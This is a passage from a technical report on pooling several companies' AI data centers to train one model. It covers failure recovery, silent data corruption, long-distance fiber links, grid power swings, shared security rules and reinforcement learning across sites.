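The formula becomes less accurate when saves take up much of the time between failures, but an exact calculation for the first row gives a similar figure, 48%.

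Servers can shorten the stop by copying the checkpoint to their main memory and writing it to storage while training continues. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that this cut the stop from 23.6 to 5.4 seconds for a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory. In a first version, too many servers wrote at once, and their traffic competed with the training data on the same network and crashed the job.

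The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's proposal to skip storage for routine saves. Each GPU would copy its data to four other GPUs, and a replacement could fetch it from any of them. Google similarly kept copies in memory for the first *Gemini*, and goodput, the share of time spent on useful steps, rose to 97%, from 85% in earlier runs.

Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs. It calculates that a run could grow to about 70 million GPUs before saving a checkpoint to storage took as long as the time between failures, or to 560 million if it saved to memory. A run would make hardly any progress at those sizes, so the practical limits are lower, but still well above a million. However, Epoch AI's formula leaves out restart time, which is the larger problem at this scale.

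### Why restarting is the bottleneck

Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronous run on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after much work to speed it up. If a run failed every 18 minutes and each restart took ten, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go to training.

Several steps add up to these ten minutes. Finding replacement GPUs can take up to five minutes if the job releases all its GPUs, though keeping a few on standby shortens this. The collective library then must reconnect every GPU, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes Meta's version of the library, also finds that this start-up time grows faster than the number of GPUs. Finally, the first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the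 software has to compile code and load data.

With a million GPUs and a failure every three minutes, a ten-minute restart would have about a 4% chance of finishing before the next failure. A run that stops completely for each failure would make almost no progress unless restarts became much faster.

Cluster size is only part of the reason for slow restarts. Loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes on Lablup's 480 GPUs, while Foreman reports that reloading the 20-billion-parameter model's checkpoint at Argonne took about a minute.

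### Spare chips

A large cluster needs few spares for its size. Epoch AI calculates that a million GPUs in servers of eight would lose 20 servers an hour. If replacing a server takes a day, 480 spares, less than 0.4% of the total, are enough. Smaller clusters need a larger share. Argonne kept 10 spare servers for a job on 512, and Lablup had three for 60, though Lablup's spares were often busy with other work.

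A spare also has to be connected by the fast links, since tensor parallelism needs them. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google builds its pods from blocks of 64 chips and joins the blocks through switches whose movable mirrors redirect light between fibers. If a block fails, the switches can connect another block from anywhere in the pod. An Ironwood pod has 144 blocks, so it can run four jobs of 32 blocks each and keep 16 blocks as spares.

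In a pool of several makes of chip, each owner would need its own spares, because a spare TPU can't replace an Nvidia GPU inside a rack.

### Continuing with fewer chips

Elastic training avoids a full restart when a group of chips fails. Under data parallelism, each group holds a complete copy of the model, so the others can continue with a smaller batch while the failed group recovers.

Google used this method for *Gemini 2.5*. When part of a pod failed, the run lost tens of seconds instead of the ten minutes or more it would have spent waiting for working machines. It then continued at about 97% of full speed until the failed part was working again.

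Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's version on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 groups that each held a copy of the model. NCCL can't easily drop a member during a run, so they wrote a separate all-reduce for the exchange between groups. In this all-reduce, CPUs control which groups take part, and GPUs move and add the data.

A group that comes back has an outdated model, and the others keep training while it catches up. It copies a healthy group's state from the end of the previous step, then contributes a gradient of zeros to the current step. The all-reduce gives it the same total gradient as the other groups, so all groups have identical parameters again after the update.

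Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises the effective training time from 44% to 80%. They assume that all groups stop for three minutes per failure and that the other 11 then train for the remaining seven minutes of the repair. In the full-scale test, however, the run stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when that group returned. The 80% figure therefore seems to depend on two later fixes, which Meta had not yet tested at that scale.

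Occasionally losing groups didn't noticeably harm the model in smaller experiments. Meta trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed up to three groups at once. The error fluctuated more for a while, then returned to the level of an uninterrupted run.

At Llama 3's per-GPU failure rate, a run on a million GPUs would fail every three minutes on average. Even a three-minute stop after each failure would be too long, so elastic training would need stops closer to the tens of seconds that Google reports.

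### Faults that don't stop the run

Some faulty chips keep working, but slowly, and a synchronous run then slows to their speed. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Such faults are also easy to miss. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's monitoring system found 38,236 failures with a clear error signal in three months and 5,948 without one.

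Silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong number and reports no error, is more dangerous. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to hidden hardware defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use.

A crash is obvious and loses some minutes of work. A wrong number can spread through the all-reduce to every copy of the model, and every later checkpoint then contains the error. To repair the model, engineers have to work out when the corruption began, go back to a checkpoint from before then, and repeat all the training since. They also have to find the faulty chip, or it may corrupt the run again.

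The damage from a fault varies widely. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) introduced faults into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some were as harmless as rounding errors. Others caused brief jumps in the error, lasting changes to the parameters, or invalid numbers that spread through the model. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage from a fault in the forward pass depends on where it occurs. Faults in the calculations that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to had especially lasting effects.

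Engineers at Meta traced one case to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, whose values had jumped by more than 10 million. They traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days.

Silent corruption is rare per chip but would be routine in a very large run. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of Llama 3's training interruptions to it, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 cases in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At these rates, a million accelerators would have a case every two to three and a half hours. The rates include only the cases that engineers detected.

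Detecting corruption doesn't have to slow training much. The system in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* looks for signs of corruption with a lightweight test and confirms them with a more thorough one. Together, the tests reduce performance by 0.86%. Altenbernd and Wiesner recalculate the latest step whenever an update looks suspicious. Google's Ironwood chips include added hardware that tests the matrix units before they enter service.

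Google and Meta also repeat calculations and check that the results match exactly. This requires identical chips and software, because different makes of chip round numbers differently. A pool would have to run these checks separately on each make.

### Google's simulation with 1.2 million chips

Google tested its loosely synchronised method, in which learners train without waiting for one another, against a very high failure rate. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a simulation with these assumptions:

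- Each chip causes one interruption a year, at a random time.
- When a chip fails, its whole slice, a fixed group of TPUs, leaves the run and returns after a random delay.
- Each removal or return of a slice takes a fixed time, in the tens of seconds, during which the affected learner stops.
- All working chips run at the same constant speed.

| Chips | Time between interruptions | Goodput, rigid synchronous run | Goodput, elastic synchronous run | Goodput, eight learners |
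|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 1.8 minutes | 57% | 80% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

If 1.2 million chips are split equally among eight learners, each has 150,000, and a failure stops only the learner it occurs in. The eight learners therefore reach the same goodput as one elastic run with 150,000 chips. At least one of the eight was training practically all the time.

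The chart in Douillard's summary of the research compares 88% with the rigid run's 27%. The 58% for elastic training is the fairer comparison, because Google already used elastic training for Gemini 2.5.

The advantage is also smaller at the failure rates that companies have measured. At Llama 3's rate, a million chips would fail about as often as 170,000 chips in the simulation. The first row is the closest match, and it suggests a goodput of around 70% for a rigid run, somewhat over 85% for an elastic one and nearly 98% for eight learners.

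On the other hand, the simulation may understate how much time the rigid run would lose. Its results imply a loss of little more than a minute per interruption, whereas Meta's restarts took up to ten. Assuming ten minutes per interruption would favour elastic training and separate learners much more strongly.

Google only simulated the million chips. It trained real models on roughly a thousand chips and shrank the batches to imitate the simulated failures. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model trained by eight learners had the same average text score as one trained without failures, and its image score was 0.2 percentage points lower. Using 16 learners raised the simulated goodput to 93%, but a smaller model trained that way scored slightly lower.

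### What several owners would add and remove

A pool with several owners has more parts that can fail. In a synchronous run, a break in a long-distance link can hold up every campus, even if all the chips are working. Separate learners can keep training, but a learner that has been disconnected too long needs a fresh copy of the model.

That copy requires much more bandwidth than ordinary merges. Google's method sends the parameters and two sets of optimizer data, each as large as the parameters. For a model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bytes per number, that is 960 terabits. Google's experiments allowed 24 steps for a recovery. With 5-second steps, the transfer would have to finish in two minutes, which requires 8 terabits per second. A link of 340 gigabits per second, enough for the merges themselves, would need 47 minutes. A large campus can usually restore a failed group from another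 group on the same site, so this limit matters mainly when the whole campus has lost its copy.

Maintenance is also harder to coordinate with several owners. It caused 6% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. During Llama 3's training, Meta updated a few servers at a time, about once a day, according to Epoch AI. If three owners each did this on their own schedule, a rigid synchronous run could stop three times a day for maintenance alone. The owners could agree on common maintenance times, or use elastic training to let each site drop out in turn.

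Owners also detect faults differently. Lablup relies mainly on error codes from Nvidia's GPU driver, which don't cover network adapters or optical cables. When it compared its failures with those in a ByteDance study, several categories had no counterpart. TPUs and Trainium don't use Nvidia's driver, so a pool would need a common way to describe faults.

The owners would also have to share detailed monitoring data. When a run hangs, every chip may appear to be waiting for another. Meta's diagnostic tool collects records from all the GPUs and traces the hang back to the one that stopped first. It identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures. An owner who could see only its own chips might learn only that they were waiting for another site.

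Lablup's cluster shows that such cooperation can work. Five organisations, including the cloud operator, the model's developer and the storage supplier, shared one monitoring system. They found a storage bottleneck that had appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. But they were partners with different roles, and rival developers might not want to reveal how their machines perform.

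Using separate sites also helps, because many failures can be confined to one site. Suppose four campuses with 250,000 chips each train as separate learners. At Llama 3's failure rate, each campus would be interrupted every 12 minutes while the other three kept training. In a rigid synchronous run, all four would stop every three minutes. Each campus could also use elastic training internally, so that most failures would stop only a small fraction of its chips for long.

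A pool could also survive the loss of an entire site. A fire, flood or power cut can destroy or disable every chip on a campus and erase any checkpoints in their memory. If each campus holds the whole model, the others can continue training and later send the affected campus a copy. But silent corruption can spread, because a merge can carry one campus's wrong numbers to all the others. The owners would need to check each update before accepting it.

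## Could the firms' existing campuses be linked, and how soon?

A ring of about 6,000 km of fiber could link six of the largest AI sites in the United States, each with a different owner. For loosely synchronised training, the owners could probably rent connections on existing networks. Synchronous training would need dedicated fiber on every stretch, and laying it could take years where no spare cable is in the ground. The sites may be a bigger obstacle than the connections, because they are already busy and each has limited power.

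### Six sites on a map

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for late November 2026. IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to that. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Chips | IT power, megawatts | Thousand H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475 |
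| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818 |
| Four sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa | Google | possibly Google DeepMind | TPU v4 to v7 | 852 | 837 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Nvidia B300 | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | 636 | 769 |
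| Total | | | | 5,271 | 5,688 |

The Google row is the sum of the figures in Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln*. All these numbers are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Together, the six have nearly four times the computing power of Colossus 2 alone. At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could complete about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. That is slightly above the training run size at which utilization starts to fall under the cautious 2024 assumptions.

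Fiber rarely runs in a straight line, because it follows roads and railways. Telecompetitor's *Zayo Announces 400G Availability on Dark Fiber Routes* lists two new routes by Zayo, an American fiber company, with 620 km of fiber from Chicago to Columbus and 840 km from Chicago to Minneapolis. These lengths are 1.4 to 1.5 times the straight-line distances, so the next table multiplies each straight-line distance by 1.4 to estimate the fiber length.

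| Stretch | Straight line, km | Estimated fiber, km | Delay, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene to Memphis | 940 | 1,320 | 6.6 ms |
| Memphis to Atlanta | 540 | 760 | 3.8 ms |
| Atlanta to New Albany | 750 | 1,050 | 5.3 ms |
| New Albany to New Carlisle | 360 | 500 | 2.5 ms |
| New Carlisle to Council Bluffs | 780 | 1,090 | 5.5 ms |
| Council Bluffs to Abilene | 1,030 | 1,440 | 7.2 ms |
| Whole ring | 4,400 | 6,160 | 31 ms |

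A delay of 31 milliseconds is 0.6% of a 5-second training step and 3% of a 1-second step. Even if detours and equipment doubled the delay, distance alone would not rule out synchronous training with steps of several seconds.

### What each link would need

Suppose the six sites train a 10-trillion-parameter model in 5-second steps. The gradient is 160 terabits, and if the sites are connected in a two-way ring, each link carries five-sixths of the gradient in each direction.

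| Method | Bandwidth of each link | What could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waiting for at most 5% of each step | about 600 terabits per second | 12 fiber pairs |
| Synchronous, sending during the whole backward pass | about 40 terabits per second | one fiber pair |
| Loosely synchronised, with 4-bit compression | about 0.34 terabits per second | one 400-gigabit connection |

The first two rows assume 50 terabits per second per pair, within the 20 to 60 that Patel and colleagues considered typical in 2024. The second row is an ideal case, because gradients have to leave as soon as the chips compute them and arrive without interruption.

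The cheapest starting point is dark fiber, which is cable already in the ground with no equipment at its ends. To use it, the owner installs transponders, which each turn data into light of one precise wavelength, and multiplexers, which combine dozens of wavelengths on a single pair of fibers. The owner can start with a few wavelengths and add more later without digging.

The cable also needs an amplifier every 60 to 100 km. The whole ring would have 60 to 100 amplifier sites, each needing its own land and electricity. After every three amplifiers, another device evens out the strengths of the wavelengths.

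Each campus also needs enough outward-facing ports. Two links of 600 terabits per second take 1,500 ports of 800 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counts 50,000 GPUs in each of Abilene's eight buildings, and at 400 gigabits per second each, they could send more than 100 times as much data as the two links can carry. But the ports have to be on switches at the edge of the campus, and an owner who planned for less outside traffic would need to buy more of these switches and rearrange the network behind them.

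### How long the fiber would take

Loosely synchronised training could start soonest, because 400-gigabit connections are already on sale. The American network operator Lumen offers this speed on more than 90,000 miles (145,000 km) of routes, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network*. Zayo has upgraded its North American core network to the same speed. The owners would still have to connect each campus to these networks and install the equipment, which should take months rather than years.

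A synchronous run needs much more capacity, and fiber companies are building it for AI customers. Zayo (2026) is adding 8,000 miles of routes with more than 15 million miles of fiber. That averages about 1,900 fibers per route, or 940 pairs, so the 12 pairs needed for a synchronous run would use just over 1% of them. Fierce Network's *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI* lists new routes from Denver to Chicago, Columbus to Indianapolis and Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia. The Denver–Chicago route runs roughly parallel to the ring's stretch between Iowa and Indiana, but none of the three directly connects any two of the six sites.

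Other customers want this fiber too. A large AI company is already the main customer for Zayo's new construction. In July 2026, Google signed a deal worth more than $1 billion for Verizon's dark fiber, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*. Lumen has reserved a tenth of the glassmaker Corning's worldwide fiber production for two years. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* reports that demand for long-distance dark fiber among Zayo's customers doubled in 2025. It also warns that a site can have plenty of power but poor connections, so a pool might need new cable to reach the nearest main route.

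Laying new cable takes longer. The company BIG Fiber obtained $250 million in May 2026 for networks in cities including Atlanta, and it expects the first new sections to open in early 2027 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Big Fiber’s $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes*, 2026). Some of those sections were already under construction.

Long routes cross more land and need more permits. A progress report published by NTIA (2026), the US telecommunications agency, describes a Zayo route in Texas where construction began in April 2025. At the end of that year, Zayo had 10 of the 11 permits it needed from the state's transport department but was still waiting for some railway permits, a signature from the state land office and a lease agreement for one amplifier site. On federal land, agencies have up to 270 days to decide on a permit, according to Compute Law Blog's *Long haul and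 middle mile fiber for AI data centers*.

None of these sources gives the total time from planning to operation for a long route. Two years or more seems realistic for a stretch without usable fiber, and a ring would not be complete until its slowest stretch was finished.

By then, a single campus may have almost as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that the Wisconsin campus will grow from 369 megawatts to 2,263 by mid-2028 and match 4.5 million H100s, about 80% of what the six have together today. The six will also have grown, but a pool is most useful if it can start on existing fiber.

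### Why each site has its own speed

A site's power limit doesn't determine how fast it can train. Abilene has a lower power limit than New Carlisle but 25% more computing power, because its chips do more per watt. Identical GPUs can also run at different speeds, depending on how much power each rack gets. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how engineers limited each GPU to 1,020 watts to keep a rack of Nvidia GB200s within its power budget.

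A campus's speed also changes during a run as its owner adds buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that Abilene grew from 412 megawatts at the start of September 2026 to 824 at the start of November. Over a 100-day run beginning that September, Abilene's proper share of the batch would have roughly doubled.

At Prometheus, the power supply determines when chips can start running. Meta put up large tents for its servers in Ohio and is building gas-fired power plants beside them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that 12 of the tents looked finished at the end of August, but their power plants weren't ready. Colossus 2 also relies on gas turbines, which its owner installed just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

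The main benefit of pooling is that these sites already have power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that the wait for power affects a new data center's economics more than electricity prices or taxes do. In its model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. A pool could use over 5 gigawatts without a new grid connection.

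However, pooling doesn't create electricity or move it between sites. If Memphis has spare power and idle chips, the owners can send it a larger share of the training text. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, but there is probably less spare power than that suggests, because the gap comes from idle time and maintenance.

### When every campus pauses at once

In synchronous training, chips use nearly their maximum power while they compute and much less while they wait for data. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of an H100 whose power use falls by 80% within milliseconds. Because all the chips pause together, the whole site's power demand falls and rises with every step.

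*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why these power swings are dangerous. In one large training job, the swings were strongest at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Parts of a power grid can resonate in the same range, long transmission lines at less than one cycle per second and neighbouring power plants at about 1 to 2.5. Repeated swings at a matching frequency build up an oscillation in the grid. Swings at higher frequencies, from about seven cycles per second, can damage the shafts of power plant turbines.

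Utilities already see the effects. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements by the utility Dominion that showed an oscillation of 0.40 cycles per second from data centers. Engineers first mistook it for a fault in the grid's stability. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites reports linking AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second.

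A synchronous pool would make this worse, because distant sites would swing in step. With 5-second steps, their demand would swing 0.2 times per second, and a delay of at most 31 milliseconds would be too short to spread out their pauses. Texas has its own grid, but the other five sites are all on the one that covers the eastern United States. If those five ran at their full 4.4 gigawatts, accelerators used half of that, and accelerator power fell by 80% in each pause, demand would swing by about 1.8 gigawatts at every step. In 2019, a swing of about 200 megawatts at a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the eastern grid. They caused no serious disruption, but the swing from an unprotected pool would be about nine times as large.

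Overlapping the exchange with computing reduces the power swings by shortening the pauses. Microsoft's Firefly software reduces them by giving GPUs extra multiplications whenever their activity drops. This slows training by less than 5% but wastes electricity. It also requires the owner of the machines and the developer to work closely together, because cloud customers usually control their GPUs directly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that similar software completely removed the swings on a cluster that spanned a region.

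Nvidia's GB200 has a built-in alternative that keeps each GPU's power above a chosen minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of full power, energy use rose by 10.5%. The feature wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable for a GPU that serves about five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates that the feature lasts one to two years and calls it impractical in the long term. Oracle instead uses a mix of methods that includes software.

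Batteries or capacitors in the racks waste the least energy, because they charge during pauses and discharge during computing, but they cost more and take up space. EasyRider, a rack power supply of this kind, turns a sudden drop in power draw into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage in the racks with smoothing on the GPUs.

Each owner would have to meet its own utility's rules, which differ by region. If a utility allows a 100-megawatt job's power draw to vary by only 10 megawatts, the GB200's built-in smoothing isn't enough, because it still leaves a range of at least 20%.

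Interruptions change power demand more than ordinary training steps do. If one campus fails and the others stop to wait for it, demand on the grid can fall by several gigawatts at once and return just as suddenly. NVIDIA says that power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. Limits on how fast a site may increase its demand could therefore lengthen every restart, unless the chips keep drawing power while they wait.

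Separate learners would avoid much of this, because their steps wouldn't coincide. The combined demand of six equal sites with unrelated rhythms would typically swing about 2.4 times as much as one site's, instead of six times as much if they were in step. Each site would still need to smooth its own demand. Choukse and colleagues ask researchers to look for less synchronous ways of training.

### When a utility cuts one site's power

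Utilities sometimes need large customers to use less power, for example during a heat wave. Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* describes trials by Emerald AI, Nvidia and others in which AI data centers cut their power use during peak demand while protecting their most important jobs.

In a synchronous pool, a site that loses electrical power can hold up the others. Suppose Abilene loses 30% of its electrical power and slows by the same proportion. If each site's share of the batch stays fixed, the other five sites must wait for Abilene, and the whole pool runs at 70% of its normal speed. If the owners recalculate the shares, the pool loses only 30% of Abilene's contribution, which is 18% of the total computing capacity, so it keeps about 95% of its speed.

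Recalculating the shares requires every owner to report its current speeds, and advance warning of planned cuts would also help. With separate learners, Abilene's weight would fall automatically.

A site with its own gas turbines depends less on the grid, but a fault in its power plant has the same effect on the pool.

### What separate owners would have to share

All six sites would have to train exactly the same model. Each site would need its own version of the code for its chips, but every version must split text into tokens the same way, follow the same plan for which text each site uses, and arrange the numbers the sites exchange in the same format. When engineers change a setting during the run, the change has to take effect at every site at the same step or merge.

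Distributing the training text is easy. At 4 bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens would take up 60 terabytes, as much as three exchanges of the 10-trillion-parameter model's gradient. The model is more sensitive. With data parallelism, every site holds all the parameters, so each owner could copy the complete model unless the hardware stopped owners from reading their own chips' memory. Encrypting the links protects the gradients from outsiders, but the chips have to decrypt them before adding them up. A pipeline would give each site only some of the layers, but the run would then depend on every site.

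A shared network might have to satisfy security rules like OpenAI's. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI said that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes training in isolated environments and a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

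A rule against internet access needn't forbid a joint run, because the campuses could be linked by private fiber. But if one campus has internet access, the link gives the others an indirect route to the internet, so all the owners would need equally strict isolation. They would also need a common stop order that works on every make of chip, including any chips that are restarting when the order is given.

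Another of OpenAI's security measures is harder to combine with a joint run, which would add a new service shared by several companies. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems and tightened the boundaries between them, so that an attacker who breaks into one job can't easily reach others.

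Loosely synchronised training makes this service easier to secure. Each campus can run its own training program and accept only blocks of numbers, in a fixed format and at expected times, so nobody outside needs permission to start programs on its chips. In a synchronous run, the sites exchange data at every step and usually depend on a common control system, which gives an attacker more to exploit and leaves less time to check each update.

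### Who is using the chips now

None of the six sites is being kept idle for a joint run. Amazon's chips in New Carlisle both train Claude and run it for users, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025). SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Outsiders don't know how the other owners divide their chips between training and serving users. Epoch AI warns that a whole data center isn't necessarily available for one run.

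The pool's advantage depends heavily on how much of each site the owners can free up. With half of each site, the pool would have less than twice the computing power of Colossus 2. With a quarter, it would have slightly less than Colossus 2, so a developer who could use all of Colossus 2 would be better off without the pool.

Owners do let rivals use large amounts of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* says Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, an older 340-megawatt SpaceXAI site in Memphis with Nvidia chips. The agreement gives one developer control of the whole site, so it avoids most of the problems of a joint run.

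Anthropic now has access to Nvidia chips in Memphis and Amazon chips in Indiana. The sites are about 1,100 km apart by fiber, which causes a delay of roughly 6 milliseconds. Training one model on both would let Anthropic test a link between data centers with different owners and different makes of chip, while keeping the code and the model under its own control.

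## Does reinforcement learning make pooling easier?

Reinforcement learning works much better on scattered computers than pretraining does. Most of its computing goes into generating rollouts, which are the model's scored attempts at tasks, and the machines that generate them don't have to exchange gradients. The coding company Cursor has trained a model with about a trillion parameters this way, using rollout machines in the United States and Europe, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The chips that update the model still need fast links to one another.

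### The loop

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining and repeats four stages:

1. The trainer, a tightly connected group of chips, sends the model's current parameters to the rollout machines.
2. The rollout machines run the model on tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program.
3. Another program scores each attempt, for example by running software tests.
4. The trainer receives the attempts and scores, calculates a gradient from them and updates the parameters.

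In a common method, the model tries each task several times, and the trainer compares the scores. Suppose one of four attempts passes the tests and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The trainer makes the words of the successful attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every score equals the average, so the trainer makes no change based on that task.

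Rollout machines don't need each other's results, so a slow or broken one doesn't stop the rest. A large model still has to be split across several chips with fast links, but the group can be small because it holds only the parameters and some working data. At 4 bits each, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, or a quarter of the memory in one Nvidia Rubin rack, whereas training the same model takes at least eight racks.

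Generating synthetic training data is simpler still, because it involves no loop. A finished model generates text, and developers later train another model on it. Each site has to receive the finished model's parameters only once, and the text can arrive a week late without causing problems. At 4 bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes. Sending them over 100 days requires less than 4 megabits per second, which an ordinary home connection could handle.

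### How much data has to travel

A full copy of the parameters is as large as a gradient in the same number format. But the trainer sends it far less often, typically every few minutes to tens of minutes, according to *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The table assumes a 10-trillion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers and one new copy every ten minutes.

| What crosses the link | Size | Interval | Average traffic |
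|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients in synchronous pretraining | 160 terabits | 5 seconds | 32 terabits per second |
| Full parameter copy | 160 terabits | 10 minutes | 270 gigabits per second |
| Only the parameters that changed | 3.8 terabits | 10 minutes | 6.4 gigabits per second |

The last row is based on *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested a 120-billion-parameter model. When 3% of the parameters changed, the compressed changes were 2.4% of the full model's size. At that size, a rollout site would need one five-thousandth of the traffic of synchronous pretraining.

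Rollout machines may sit idle until the new parameters arrive, and averages don't show this idle time. Over a single 400-gigabit connection, which network operators already sell, sending a full copy of the parameters would take almost seven minutes, while sending only the changes would take about ten seconds.

Rollout machines send back much less data than they receive. A batch of 512 attempts with 32,000 tokens each comes to about 66 megabytes of text. The machines also return records such as the probability of each token, but these too are small compared with a full copy of the model.

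### Why so few parameters change

In the talk *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, Jiang (2026), an engineer at the cloud company Modal, explains that under 1% of the parameters used by rollout machines may change from one version to the next. This happens because the parameters are rounded. In the usual 16-bit format, a parameter near 1 changes only if an update moves it by about 0.004. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, more than a thousand times too small. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which these small updates add up, so the rounded number may change many steps later.

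*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of gradient entries were nonzero, even though about 99% of the rounded parameters stayed the same. Leaving out unchanged values therefore saves almost nothing in an ordinary gradient exchange. It would also save less in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, because pretraining updates are roughly 100 times larger.

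Other measurements are close to Modal's figure, though some are higher. Jiang and colleagues at Nvidia found that 0.6% to 1.2% of parameters changed per step early in training, and about 2% in later steps of two Qwen3 models. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.6% for Llama 3 8B.

In an example from Modal's talk, 500 gigabytes shrink to 500 megabytes, a thousandfold reduction. A hundredfold reduction has more support. Ruan and colleagues reached 79-fold for an 8-billion-parameter model, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports about 100-fold. These savings also depend on the Adam family of optimizers, which make small, even updates. Some developers now use Muon instead, and Jiang leaves open whether its updates are equally sparse.

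### Tests between data centers

Even without sparse updates, software can avoid sending the same parameters over a long link more than once. ByteDance's TensorHub tracks which machines hold the latest version of the parameters. When a new version appears, one group of chips in the distant data center fetches it, and the others copy it from that group over the fast local network.

Ye and colleagues tested TensorHub on a 9-billion-parameter model, with 16 trainer GPUs in one data center and 8 rollout GPUs in another. With an earlier method, each group of rollout GPUs fetched its own copy of the model over the link between the data centers, and all eight GPUs waited 7.8 seconds. With TensorHub, the two GPUs in the first group waited 2.5 seconds and the other six waited 0.45 seconds. A complete training step took 60 seconds, down from 68 with the earlier method.

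This test was easy in one respect, because each server had a 200-gigabit connection and the model was small. But the principle matters more for a large pool, because each campus has to receive only one copy of each new version of the model, however many chips it uses for rollouts.

AuroraRL works over much slower links. Ruan and colleagues used it to train models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions, over ordinary connections of 1 to 10 gigabits per second. By sending only changes, they came within 9% of the speed of a single data center with a fast network. AuroraRL also assigns each machine rollouts in proportion to its measured speed and bandwidth, so older and newer GPUs can work together.

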